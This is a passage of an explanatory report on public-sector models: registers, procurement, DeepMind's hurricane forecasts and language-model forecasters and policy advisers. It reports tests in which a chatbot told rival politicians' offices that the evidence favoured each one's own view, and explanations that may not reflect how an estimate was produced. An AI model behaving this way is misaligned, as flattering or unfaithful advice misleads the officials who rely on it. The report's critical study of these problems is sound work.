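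Hallett wants governments to publish technical advice at the earliest opportunity in a future emergency. The UK Government agrees in principle, but would let the government of the day withhold advice that could lead to harmful outcomes. Some exception is reasonable, because publishing a projection can change behaviour for the worse. But ministers would decide for themselves when the advice they had received was too dangerous to publish. An independent person could review each refusal, and a fixed date for publication would limit the damage if the reviewer let ministers withhold too much.

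### Registers and their gaps

Claimants can't ask who is responsible for a model if they don't know it exists, and the people whom the Dutch SyRI system flagged didn't know about it. Several governments now have public registers meant to solve this problem.

Britain's oldest model registers are the lists of business critical models that Macpherson recommended. The National Audit Office found that by 2022 departments held 962 such models, but only nine of the 17 departments surveyed had published a list since 2013, and only four had updated theirs since January 2017. The auditors looked for public information on 75 models and found none for 45 of them. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then asked for clearer rules, which the UK Government's *Addendum to the Aqua Book* (2023) supplied. Results since have been mixed. The Department for Work and Pensions (2026) published a list that was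 current in June. The Department for Transport, whose model prompted the reform, still updates its *DfT register of business critical models* (2014), but its November 2025 list was the first since April 2021.

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in 2021, covers algorithmic tools that affect the public. Public bodies use it to record what each tool does, how staff oversee it, who supplied it and which senior person is responsible. The government made it compulsory for central departments in 2024, but they had published only 33 records by January 2025. The records cover only the tools that public bodies have reported, so they don't show what share of the tools in use is missing.

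Australia required most federal agencies to publish a statement on their use of AI by February 2025 and to appoint an accountable official. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, checked compliance six months after the deadline. They found no public list of the agencies that had to comply. An automated search of government websites first found only 29 statements, and they eventually collected 110, but they found none for 30 bodies that may fall under the policy. Eleven of the 110 did not mention an accountable official, including eight from bodies that were using AI. Nineteen mostly repeated or paraphrased the official standard. Agencies face no penalty for breaching the policy, and the researchers doubt that a court would enforce it.

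American federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses each year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 inventories it examined contained incomplete or inaccurate entries. The consolidated list for 2024, as first published, had more than 1,700 uses, and agencies had marked 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. The label lets a journalist or lawyer start with those 227. But each agency decides which of its uses get the label, and the Pentagon does not have to list its uses individually.

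A register supplies at most a name and a short explanation. It would work better if the office running it could block departments from using unregistered tools, or at least publicly name those that had not reported. The Australian researchers suggest a milder version, a central list of every body the policy covers, with links to the statements.

### Buying a model as making policy

By the time a tool appears in a register, a department has already bought it, and the supplier may have made the important choices. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that this is where accountability fails. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

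1. Designing a model involves choices of policy, such as what it should predict, which data it should learn from, and whether it is worse to flag an innocent person or miss a guilty one.
2. If an American agency made such choices in a regulation, it would normally have to give reasons, consult the public and defend the result in court.
3. When it buys a model, it follows purchasing rules instead. These protect price and fair competition, and usually only a losing bidder can use them to bring a challenge.
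4. The agency therefore makes policy without the reasons, the consultation or the review.
5. It should treat the important design choices as policy, even when a supplier builds the model.

The third step also applies to the West Coast case, in which Virgin could sue and passengers could not. As an example of the first step, Mulligan and Bamberger cite Wisconsin, which seems to have let the maker of COMPAS decide how gender would affect the scores. They also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records about six algorithmic programs. Only one jurisdiction could supply the algorithm and the details of its development. Most agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or how they would know whether it had.

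Mulligan and Bamberger want government to have its own technical experts to help agencies question suppliers, and want agencies to assess a system's effects in public before adopting it. They also favour "contestable design", in which staff can see and change the settings that involve value judgements. A fraud score built this way would show the caseworker its threshold for flagging claims and how many honest claimants it is likely to flag.

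The main objection to added procedure is that it slows down useful tools. The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley argued in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) that American administrative law already has too many procedures, which well-funded opponents use to obstruct agencies. Agencies' reluctance to update the models behind their rules, described earlier, supports this view. Added procedure would be a bigger obstacle for an AI system that its supplier updates every few months. The harm from delay is also less visible than the harm from a bad model. A wrong score may lead to a lawsuit or an inquiry, but if a hospital waits an extra year for software that detects sepsis earlier, nobody reports which patients it would have saved.

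Limiting which choices need the full process would help. Mulligan and Bamberger would reserve it for design choices that restrict an agency's later discretion or settle a question of values, so mail-sorting software would be exempt. Agencies can also share the work. If forty councils buy the same fraud score, one thorough review of its formula could serve all of them until the supplier changes it, provided the contract requires the supplier to show the reviewer the formula. Each council would still have to choose its own threshold, name the official who chose it, and check the score against its own claimants.

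## Accurate AI forecasts that nobody can explain

Since June 2025, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have consulted an AI model whose makers at Google DeepMind can't fully explain why it works so well. It is the strongest case so far for relying on such a model, because anyone can check its forecasts against actual storms many times a season. A city that buys a fraud score, by contrast, may wait years to learn how good it is.

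### Records in place of equations

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and starts from the current wind, pressure, temperature and humidity in each. It then solves the equations for how air and heat move, a few minutes at a time, until it reaches next week. An AI weather model starts from the same kind of snapshot but contains none of those equations. Engineers train it on past weather, roughly like this:

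1. They give a neural network the state of the whole atmosphere at some past moment.
2. The network calculates a state for six hours later. At first this is nonsense, because its weights are random numbers.
3. A program compares the result with the weather on record and measures the error.
4. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
5. It repeats these steps over decades of weather.

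To make a forecast, the engineers enter data on today's atmosphere into the model, then feed each prediction back in as the next input. Repeating this 20 times gives a forecast for five days ahead.

Suppose a current of air is carrying a storm west at 10 knots. A simulation based only on the current would forecast that the storm will move 60 nautical miles in six hours. A neural network trained on past storms might forecast 66, if storms in similar surroundings have usually moved slightly faster than the current, but nobody could find that reason in its weights.

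The weather records used to train AI forecasting models come from a reanalysis. Nobody measured the whole atmosphere every six hours in 1985, so the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts filled the gaps by fitting a physics-based model to old readings. The reanalysis represents hurricanes poorly because its grid is too coarse to capture the strongest winds. Training a network to minimise its average error makes this worse, because it rewards hedging. If a storm might be in either of two places, a weak storm spread over both scores better than a strong one in the wrong place.

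In 2025 the European Centre's own AI model predicted the paths of storms very well but their strength no better than a simple rule based on past storms, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix that the Centre published in August 2026. DeepMind had avoided the problem by also training its model on the paths, strengths and sizes of nearly 5,000 storms (Google DeepMind, *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI*, 2025).

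DeepMind's cyclone model uses a grid of squares 28 kilometres wide, about the width of a small hurricane's eye. Meteorologists had thought that predicting a storm's strength required far finer detail. Researchers do not yet know why the coarse model does so well, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026).

This opacity through complexity is only partial. The model calculates weather for the whole globe along with the storm's path, so a forecaster can see, for example, that it predicts high pressure north of the storm, which would push the storm west. The forecaster can't find out why the model predicts that high pressure. Nobody can retrace all the arithmetic in a physics-based model either, but a meteorologist can at least read its equations.

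### Tested first, then one guide among several

DeepMind first tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024. On average, its five-day forecasts placed the storm's centre 140 kilometres closer to its actual position than forecasts from the European Centre's leading physics-based system. Kate Musgrave's team at Colorado State University then evaluated the model and found it at least as skilful as the best models in use.

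The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the National Hurricane Center, signed a research agreement with Google. Under the agreement, Google sends the Center forecasts in near real time, and NOAA evaluates new and updated model versions. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett says the Center tested AI models with its partners before using them for any operational decision. During the 2025 season, forecasters began to consult them alongside the physics-based models. Hogsett values the combination because the two types of model make different kinds of error.

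Hurricane Melissa, in October 2025, was the hardest test. A week before it reached Jamaica, the models disagreed about where it would go. The main American physics-based model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), kept predicting that it would turn out to sea, and its five-day forecasts for the storm missed by an average of 500 miles. Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025) reports that DeepMind's model predicted a Category 5 hurricane would hit Jamaica. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that this model gave the National Hurricane Center's forecasters the confidence to issue unusually aggressive forecasts. The track they predicted four days before landfall was only 11 nautical miles off.

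### Errors by lead time

One storm proves little, as Hogsett also says. The Center scores every forecast after the season, and Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give the results for 2025. These are the average errors in the predicted position of Atlantic storms, in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each):

| Hours ahead | Official forecast | DeepMind | European physics-based model | GFS | Forecasts scored |
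|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 26.8 | 193 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 37.8 | 46.0 | 170 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 65.2 | 78.9 | 135 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 102.7 | 128.6 | 103 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 126.2 | 221.3 | 78 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 174.5 | 362.3 | 59 |

DeepMind's model beat every physics-based model at every lead time, and it beat the official forecast at every lead time except five days. Its errors were 15 to 18 per cent smaller than the official ones from one to three days ahead, but only 2 per cent smaller at four days. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was slightly better for the first day, but DeepMind's errors were 27 per cent smaller at four days and 22 per cent smaller at five.

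These averages come from few storms. The Atlantic had 13 that year, and the comparison leaves out the first two because the model wasn't yet available. Successive forecasts of one storm also tend to share their errors, as state forecasts do in an election, so the 59 five-day forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests.

The results for wind speed were closer. Local 10 reported that the model beat the official forecast of storm strength at most lead times, but in the Center's published figures for the Atlantic, it did so at three of the eight lead times and tied at one.

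The results for 2026 are preliminary, since the Center's report on 2025 did not come out until the following March. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, who combined results for the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific. DeepMind's track errors at five days were as much as 30 per cent smaller than the official ones. Its strength forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones, and the most accurate strength forecasts came from a method that blends several models and corrects for their past errors.

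Hurricane Isaias struck the Florida panhandle in October 2026. Early physics-based forecasts favoured a weaker, slower storm that would land farther west. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that their landfall times were a day or more late, while DeepMind's model predicted landfall to within a few hours three days ahead. The official forecast did better on the storm's strength. Isaias was the only hurricane among the Atlantic's ten named storms that year, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so most of the evidence from 2026 comes from the Pacific.

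### The argument that accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London defended the use of unexplained AI in medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Applied to forecasts as well, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A diagnosis or forecast is useful if it is right often enough to act on.
2. Experts already rely on methods they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anybody knew how it relieved pain.
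3. An explanation guarantees little, because doctors have had plausible theories for treatments that did harm.
4. Tests can show how accurate a model is at a given task even if nobody understands how it works.
5. Choosing a less accurate model because people can explain it means accepting avoidable harm.
6. People should therefore rely on the more accurate model, for the tasks on which it has passed the tests.

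Melissa supports the claim about explanations. The GFS follows the laws of physics, and its forecast was still hundreds of miles wrong.

The claim that tests can replace understanding is unusually well founded for hurricane forecasting. The National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours while a storm lasts, and within five days each one can be checked against what the storm did. That produced 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, whereas a presidential election produces one result every four years. The Center also publishes its errors back to 1970, so anyone can see what a new model has to beat.

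However, the scorers Cangialosi, Martinez, Franklin and Hogsett all co-wrote DeepMind's *Nature* paper about the model. That is a reason for other people to repeat the scoring, which is easy enough because it only requires measuring the distance between two points on a map.

A forecast's usefulness depends on its stability as well as its accuracy. An official who orders an evacuation on Monday, cancels it on Tuesday and orders it again on Wednesday will lose the public's trust, even if each decision followed the best forecast at the time. Models can swing from one run to the next, so the Center's forecasters change their track gradually, even though this loses some accuracy. Lowry reports that when Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had by far the lowest errors, but at first its forecasts shifted much more than the official forecast did.

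Forecasters could see DeepMind's output for most of the 2025 hurricane season. If they had copied its Atlantic tracks, their average error would have been lower at every lead time up to four days. Keeping forecasts steady may justify an extra 15 nautical miles of error at three days, but nobody seems to have measured whether steadier forecasts lead to better evacuations. Forecasters also do work that track errors don't measure, such as turning a predicted storm into flood and wind warnings.

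Forecasters also don't face the choice in the fifth premise. They can consult the AI model and the physics-based models together, and when the forecasts differ, they know that the case is uncertain. A hospital with one diagnostic program and no second opinion would not have that warning.

### Rare storms, warmer seas and new versions

A model's average accuracy over a season is a poor guide to how well it forecasts the rarest storms, which do the most harm. In 2025, storms strengthened rapidly in about a tenth of the Atlantic cases. DeepMind's model was the best at predicting this two or three days ahead but did poorly at shorter range, Local 10 reports. In recent seasons, the Center's forecasters detected more of these episodes than the models they compared themselves with.

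DeepMind now runs the model up to 1,000 times for each storm, with small random differences between runs, up from 50 times in 2025. An outcome with a 1 in 200 chance would appear at least once in 50 runs only 22 per cent of the time, but it would almost certainly appear in 1,000 runs, about five times on average. The extra runs help only if the model gives the rare outcome roughly the right odds. Checking odds of 1 in 200 takes many hundreds of independent cases, but the Atlantic has only about 14 named storms a year.

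Climate change creates a related problem. The training records come mostly from cooler decades, and patterns in them may not hold over warmer seas. Physics offers some guidance, because theory sets a ceiling on a hurricane's strength, based on the temperature of the sea and of the air high above it, and this ceiling can be calculated for conditions that have never occurred. Forecasting only a few days ahead also reduces the risk, because each forecast starts from today's atmosphere and the scores would begin to show within a season or two if the old patterns were failing. An AI projection of hurricanes in 2080 would come with no such warning, so a model's record on five-day forecasts is no reason to trust its projections for 2080.

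The comparison with aspirin is weaker for AI models because they change from one version to the next, while aspirin stays the same. In September 2025, Google updated the part of its system that tracks storms, so the season's averages mix two versions. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that physics-based models are updated at most once a year, while AI models can change within weeks or months. An update that raises the average score could still make the model worse at forecasting one kind of storm.

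The Center's agreement covers the evaluation of new versions, so such updates need not surprise it. Retesting also takes little computing time. One run takes less than a minute on one of Google's chips, so 50 runs for each of 2025's 240 Atlantic forecasts would take about eight days on a single chip. The tests would have to use past storms that the engineers had not used for training, and the developer should disclose how many versions it tried. If forecasters used a fixed version each season, with updates running beside it, the track record would apply to the model they actually use.

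### A private model that depends on public data

During the 2025 season the Center received the model's forecasts but not the model itself. Google could have stopped sending them, and NOAA's announcement of the agreement doesn't cover that possibility. Google reduced this risk in August 2026 by publishing the code and weights of the version that ran during the season and of a later update. The licences let anyone use them, including commercially, so the Center or another agency could keep running those versions if Google withdrew.

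Google's list of open models does not include WeatherNext 3, the experimental successor that was already producing forecasts on Google's website in September. Forecasters who want the latest model may therefore still need the company's consent, and an open copy that nobody updates will fall behind. Releasing the weights doesn't make the open model transparent either, but university researchers can now look for the reasons it works.

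Public agencies also have their own AI models. The European Centre has published the weights of its model, which rivals DeepMind's at predicting storm tracks. NOAA built its AI version of the GFS by taking GraphCast, an earlier Google model with public weights, and retraining it on NOAA's own data. NOAA runs the retrained model itself, so no company can switch it off, though getting started would have been harder if Google had kept GraphCast secret.

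AI forecasts in turn depend on physics-based models. Google's model starts each forecast from the European Centre's physics-based estimate of the current atmosphere, and it was trained on a reanalysis that the Centre also produced with a physics-based model. Both rely on observations from satellites, weather balloons and aircraft, which governments mostly pay for. Cangialosi and colleagues found that track forecasts were more accurate when US coastal warnings or watches were in force, and they believe this is because aircraft and other instruments collect more data at those times.

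NOAA estimates that its AI model needs 0.3 per cent of the computing power of its physics-based model, the GFS, so a government looking for savings may be tempted to close the GFS. Some people speculated that federal cuts to data collection caused the GFS's worst Atlantic season in 20 years, in 2025, though Local 10 pointed out that missing data should have hurt the other global models too. A lasting loss of observations would still degrade the AI forecasts along with the rest, because they would start from less accurate data about the atmosphere.

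Shutting down the physics-based models would also make the remaining forecasts more alike. If two models each have a typical error of 100 miles and their errors are unrelated, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of about 71 miles. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the figure is 95 miles, so the second model adds little. AI models trained on the same reanalysis are likely to make similar errors. A forecaster with only those models to consult could see them all agree on the wrong forecast for a storm.

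## Language models as forecasters and policy advisers

DeepMind's hurricane model forecasts only the weather, and it was trained on decades of six-hourly records. An official who wants to know whether a ceasefire will last until the spring has no comparable data. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can attempt such questions because their developers train them on text about almost everything. The best of them now forecast about as well as the best people. Officials also ask them for policy advice, and often no outcome will show whether that advice was right.

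### From a question to a probability

A chatbot will produce a probability for almost any event, but without a search tool it has no information from after its training ended. Companies that build AI forecasters therefore surround one or more language models with a program that does research, roughly like this:

1. Somebody writes a question with a definite answer and a deadline, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by 30 June.
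2. A language model splits it into smaller questions and writes search queries.
3. The program gathers recent news and data and discards whatever is old or irrelevant.
4. Several models read the results, and each estimates a probability and gives reasons.
5. Another model compares the reasons and produces one estimate.
6. Some developers then adjust the estimate statistically. If events that the system rated at 60 per cent have happened 70 per cent of the time, the program changes a new 60 to 70.

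Cassi AI, whose system ranked first in July 2026, uses the searching and combining steps, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post from the same month, describes one forecast in detail. He asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It answered 7 per cent after five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. A second company's system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human expert gave 5 to 10 per cent. The agreement is encouraging, but two systems that read much the same websites would tend to agree even if both were wrong. The low price matters more for government. Alexander reckons that a team of human experts would take weeks and charge tens of thousands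 of dollars, so until now only a few institutions have used them.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasting. Each round has 500 questions whose answers are not yet known. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from public data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where people bet on one-off events or estimate their probability.

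The comparison includes far fewer human forecasts than AI forecasts. On 21 July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions, and the benchmark has compared AI systems with them ever since, mostly on other questions. Because the questions differ, the institute adjusts every score for difficulty. For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due, so the adjusted score measures how much a forecaster improved on that price.

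In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably reached parity with human superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 per cent of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had extrapolated parity for slightly later, in November 2026.

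A test that finds no difference between two things does not establish that they are equal, and the institute described its results cautiously. It noted that the margins of error overlapped a great deal, that the results were more consistent with parity than with outperformance, and that a comparison with 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable every year. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

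### A good score for copying

ForecastBench's question files include the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so a system can score well by repeating it. Suppose a market gives each of ten events a 90 per cent chance, and nine of them happen. The table shows four forecasters' Brier scores (lower is better) and the same scores on ForecastBench's index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score) and on which higher is better:

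| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% every time | 0.25 | 50 |
| Hesitant copier | 80% every time | 0.10 | 68 |
| Exact copier | 90% every time | 0.09 | 70 |
| Informed forecaster | 95% for the nine that happened, 70% for the one that didn't | 0.05 | 77 |

A forecaster that copies market prices exactly appears far more skilful than a coin flip, but it gives no new information to an official who can already see the market. A forecaster that copies the prices but hedges them appears nearly as skilful, yet for that official it is worse than no forecast, because it moves every price in the wrong direction.

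Real systems produce a similar pattern. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post with published code, calculates that a forecaster who submitted the supplied price unchanged would have scored 70.93 in August. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. The institute's own test models, which lack the research tools that competitors add, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying it exactly.

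Dominus then tested 527 entries against the price. It found 442 significantly worse and none reliably better after allowing for the number of tests. (With 527 tests, a few entries will beat the price by luck.) Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each was reliably better when tested alone. Dominus considers testing them alone fair because other people had singled both out beforehand. That argument is sound for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but weaker for Cassi, which attracted attention because it already led the table, largely on the same forecasts.

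*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), a self-published preprint, reaches a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of the benchmark. It also reports that larger models added no more information than smaller ones, and that the superforecasters added at least ten times as much as the models in the one round for which human forecasts were available.

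Beating a prediction market is hard because the price already reflects the work of many traders. A system that only matched the market would still be valuable to a government, because most questions officials ask have no market. But on those questions the system would have no price to start from, so its score on questions where it was given a price is a poor guide to how it would do. An agency choosing a system should ask for its results on questions where it was not given a crowd's forecast.

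### People and bots on the same questions

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objects to the whole comparison. Its reply to the July announcement, *Not So Fast*, complains that AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed at its 2024 level. Earlier in the year, the company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argued that many questions reward quick access to data more than judgement, that one of the many systems taking part may pass the human mark by chance, and that the test leaves out teamwork, updating forecasts and the skill of choosing good questions.

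Human skill probably changes little in two years, so the age of the baseline matters mainly because the people and the machines answered different questions. The best remedy is a contest in which both answer the same questions at the same time. The forecasting website Metaculus runs one, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the latest scores on 1 December. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points.

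The contest also shows that an agency's choice of bots matters. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, although combining every eligible model worked very well for forecasting Covid deaths. Four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote in August that a year earlier he had thought AI forecasters uncompetitive, but he now thought they were close to the best human forecasters. He works with a company that makes an AI forecaster, but the Metaculus scores support his view.

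These contests use questions with definite answers, but officials often ask other kinds. A minister who asks what a ban on some product would do needs a projection, which may never be tested. Forecasts of distant or unprecedented events are nearly as hard to check. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause he supports, and they gave 1 and 2.2 per cent. He decided that such systems were probably not good at this kind of question, and admitted that he had rejected their advice the first time it challenged his views. He may have been right to reject it, but a minister could use the same argument against any unwelcome forecast.

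### Advice in ministries

Few governments have documented using AI to forecast or simulate policy, but the Bank of England has. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter to Parliament from the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, mentions AI analysis that could help forecast economic growth and bank failures, though this may not involve language models. The Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on Project Logos, a simulated financial market in which language models act as portfolio managers so that central banks can watch whether the models all buy and sell together.

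Using language models for everyday advice is much more common. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026), a study for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, surveys Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Redbox, a chatbot that the British government built for officials, had over 6,000 users in the summer of 2025. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said he tried an AI tool on a German pensions bill and was astonished by how specific its wording was.

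Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, argues for such tools by describing how policymaking has failed without them. She recalls watching four men from the same school write a policy overnight in Downing Street for announcement the next morning. Her main example is a £3.7 billion reform of the probation service in 2014, which paid 21 companies according to how many offenders reoffended. Reoffending figures take two years to arrive, and nobody can attribute them to one company. The Ministry of Justice ran no pilot, and ending the contracts early cost £467 million. Gilbert writes that in almost every failure, nobody had asked the questions that would have exposed the flaws.

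If she is right, a language model could help even if it were a mediocre forecaster. An official could ask it at any hour for ten ways a scheme might fail, and the answer would quite likely include the question of how the ministry planned to measure each company's results. That question would have been more useful than any estimate of the reform's chance of success. But this works only if the model will disagree with the person asking.

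Marsh's tests give some reason to doubt this. In one, a supposed policy analyst asked a chatbot to answer two emails about regulating AI, one from the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, and the other from the office of Merz, who leads the centre-right. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The chatbot told Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and Merz's office that it favoured caution about regulation, both with medium confidence. The emails also expressed opposite worries, so the test doesn't show whether the names or the worries changed the answer. Either way, each politician would have received a briefing that agreed with them and was presented as based on evidence.

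In another test, the researchers asked the model to score the strength of an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1. It gave the argument 0.78 when they attributed it to a university research institute, and 0.58 when they attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model treated the mismatch between the argument and the foundation's position as a reason for doubt, whereas many people would think an argument must be strong if it has persuaded an opponent. Marsh presents these as small-scale trials and reports that similar changes often made no difference, but an official can't tell in advance which changes will.

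### The tariff formula of April 2025

The best-known suspicion about AI and public policy concerns the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. It is undisputed that, for most countries with which the United States had a trade deficit, the rate was half the ratio of that deficit to American imports from the country. If Americans bought goods worth $100 from a country and sold it goods worth $20, the deficit was $80 and the tariff 40 per cent. This formula produced high rates for some very poor countries that sell to the United States but can't afford to buy much from it.

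Observers soon found that several chatbots, when asked how to fix trade deficits, suggested much the same formula and warned that it was simplistic and risky. Nobody has established that an official asked one. Marsh thinks it happened but calls the example "unprovable". A person could easily think of dividing a deficit by imports, and a chatbot that searches the web after the announcement may be repeating news reports about it.

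The formula would be no better if an economist had devised it. Its origin still matters because, if it came from a chatbot, someone also received the warnings and either ignored them or never passed them on. The administration published the equation, but only a record of what officials asked, and when, could settle the question.

### What a checker would need

CovidSim's released program will still run in ten years for anyone who keeps a copy and a suitable computer. An answer from a language model is much harder to reproduce, and a department that wants outsiders to be able to check one has to record more than the question and the number:

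| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version | The supplier may have replaced it with one that answers differently. |
| The full prompt, including any standing instructions | Nobody can see whether the wording favoured an answer or supplied a market price. |
| The search results | A later search will find other pages, perhaps including the outcome. |
| The settings | The checker may run the model with more or less randomness. |
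| Every run | The official may have kept only the answer that suited. |
| A dated log, closed before the outcome | Nobody can tell a forecast from hindsight. |

Suppliers usually run language models on their own computers and retire old versions. Once a version is retired, even the department that paid for an answer can't rerun the model that produced it. Government tools also change quickly. Redbox was being phased out by October 2025, a few months after its peak, as departments moved to commercial products. A department can keep access to a model by choosing one with public weights and saving a copy. Switzerland's GovGPT, which runs on Meta's Llama, would allow this, though the best models with public weights are some months behind the best commercial ones.

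Randomness is easier to deal with. A language model usually picks each word or part of a word at random, favouring likelier ones, so the same prompt can give different answers. Suppose five runs put the chance of an event at 30, 42, 35, 55 and 38 per cent. The average is 40, but an official who ran the model once might have reported 30 or 55, and one who wanted a high figure could have stopped at the fourth run. The runs have a standard deviation s of about 9.5 points, and the average of n runs typically misses the model's long-run average by s/√n, which is about 4 points for five runs and 1 point for a hundred. A checker can't expect to match each run, so reproducing such a forecast means getting the same average and spread. At FutureSearch's price, a hundred runs would cost about $800.

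Repeating a leading prompt doesn't correct its bias, because the wording pushes every answer in the same direction. If the wording adds ten points, a hundred runs will give a precise figure that is ten points too high. The remedy is a sensitivity analysis of the question, in which the official asks it as a supporter of the policy would, then as an opponent would, and reports both answers. Marsh supports official guidance in Germany that recommends trying several prompts, but notes that the guidance he reviewed rarely explains how to detect a skewed answer that contains no factual errors.

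The search results and the date matter because rerunning a system after the event doesn't test its forecast. A program that searches in December for news about a November election will find out who won. When researchers test systems on past questions, they try to block later information, but some of it often leaks through. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench eight months before the institute did. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, gives leakage as a reason to distrust papers that rely on questions with known answers. Forecasts that a system submits before the event, as on Metaculus, don't have this problem.

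Existing records contain much less than the table sets out. *New Scientist* obtained seven ChatGPT prompts from Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. In one, he asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later, broader requests as "vexatious". Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often used chatbots for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had used no chatbots in his capacity as minister.

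### Reasons that may not be the reason

FutureSearch's system gave four reasons for its 7 per cent, including the number of viruses that cause colds and the difficulty of counting infections. The reasons sensibly support a low figure, but they don't explain why it was 7 rather than 3 or 15, and they may leave out some of what produced the number.

The explanation attached to a forecast may not describe how the figure was produced, partly because of how the systems work. If three models estimate 4, 7 and 13 per cent, the program averages them to 8, and a statistical adjustment lowers this to 6, then none of the models reached 6 by reasoning. Any explanation of that figure comes from one of the earlier estimates or from a model that wrote it afterwards. A single model's explanation may also not show how it reached its estimate, because the model generates the explanation like the rest of its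 text, by producing likely words. For example, a model that copied its estimate from a market price could still write a convincing explanation about vaccines.

The German test shows how this might mislead a reader. In the passages Marsh quotes, the model justifies its two opposite conclusions by market concentration and barriers to entry, without mentioning that each conclusion matched the recipient's own view. In the Swiss test, by contrast, the model did give the argument's source as its reason for the lower score. A reader who saw only one answer from either test couldn't have told whether its explanation was accurate or misleading.

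Officials can test a language model's explanation of an estimate by changing the prompt. If the explanation is the cost of vaccines, they can change that cost and see whether the estimate changes. They can also change a detail the explanation left out, such as the minister's name. If the estimate changes only with the minister's name, the cost of vaccines was not the real reason for it.

### One model in many offices

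Britain's pandemic modellers had several teams work separately on each question. If those teams had all used the same language model, they might have agreed because they shared its mistake. Shared errors make joint failures far more common, as they do for polls in similar states. If five agencies each have a 10 per cent chance of badly underestimating a flood, all five will do so once in 100,000 times when their errors are independent, but once in ten when they all accept one model's answer.

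The Bank of England worries about a similar problem in finance. Its *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that a weakness shared by widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and so misprice loans. In June 2026, Breeden's *Agents of change* added that AI agents that respond alike to the same triggers could make market swings worse. In its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank notes that firms find it hard to anticipate what these systems will do, and asks whether regulators could see and contain their combined behaviour. Its next *Financial Stability Report*, published on 26 November 2026, described financial firms as increasingly connected "through common technologies and providers".

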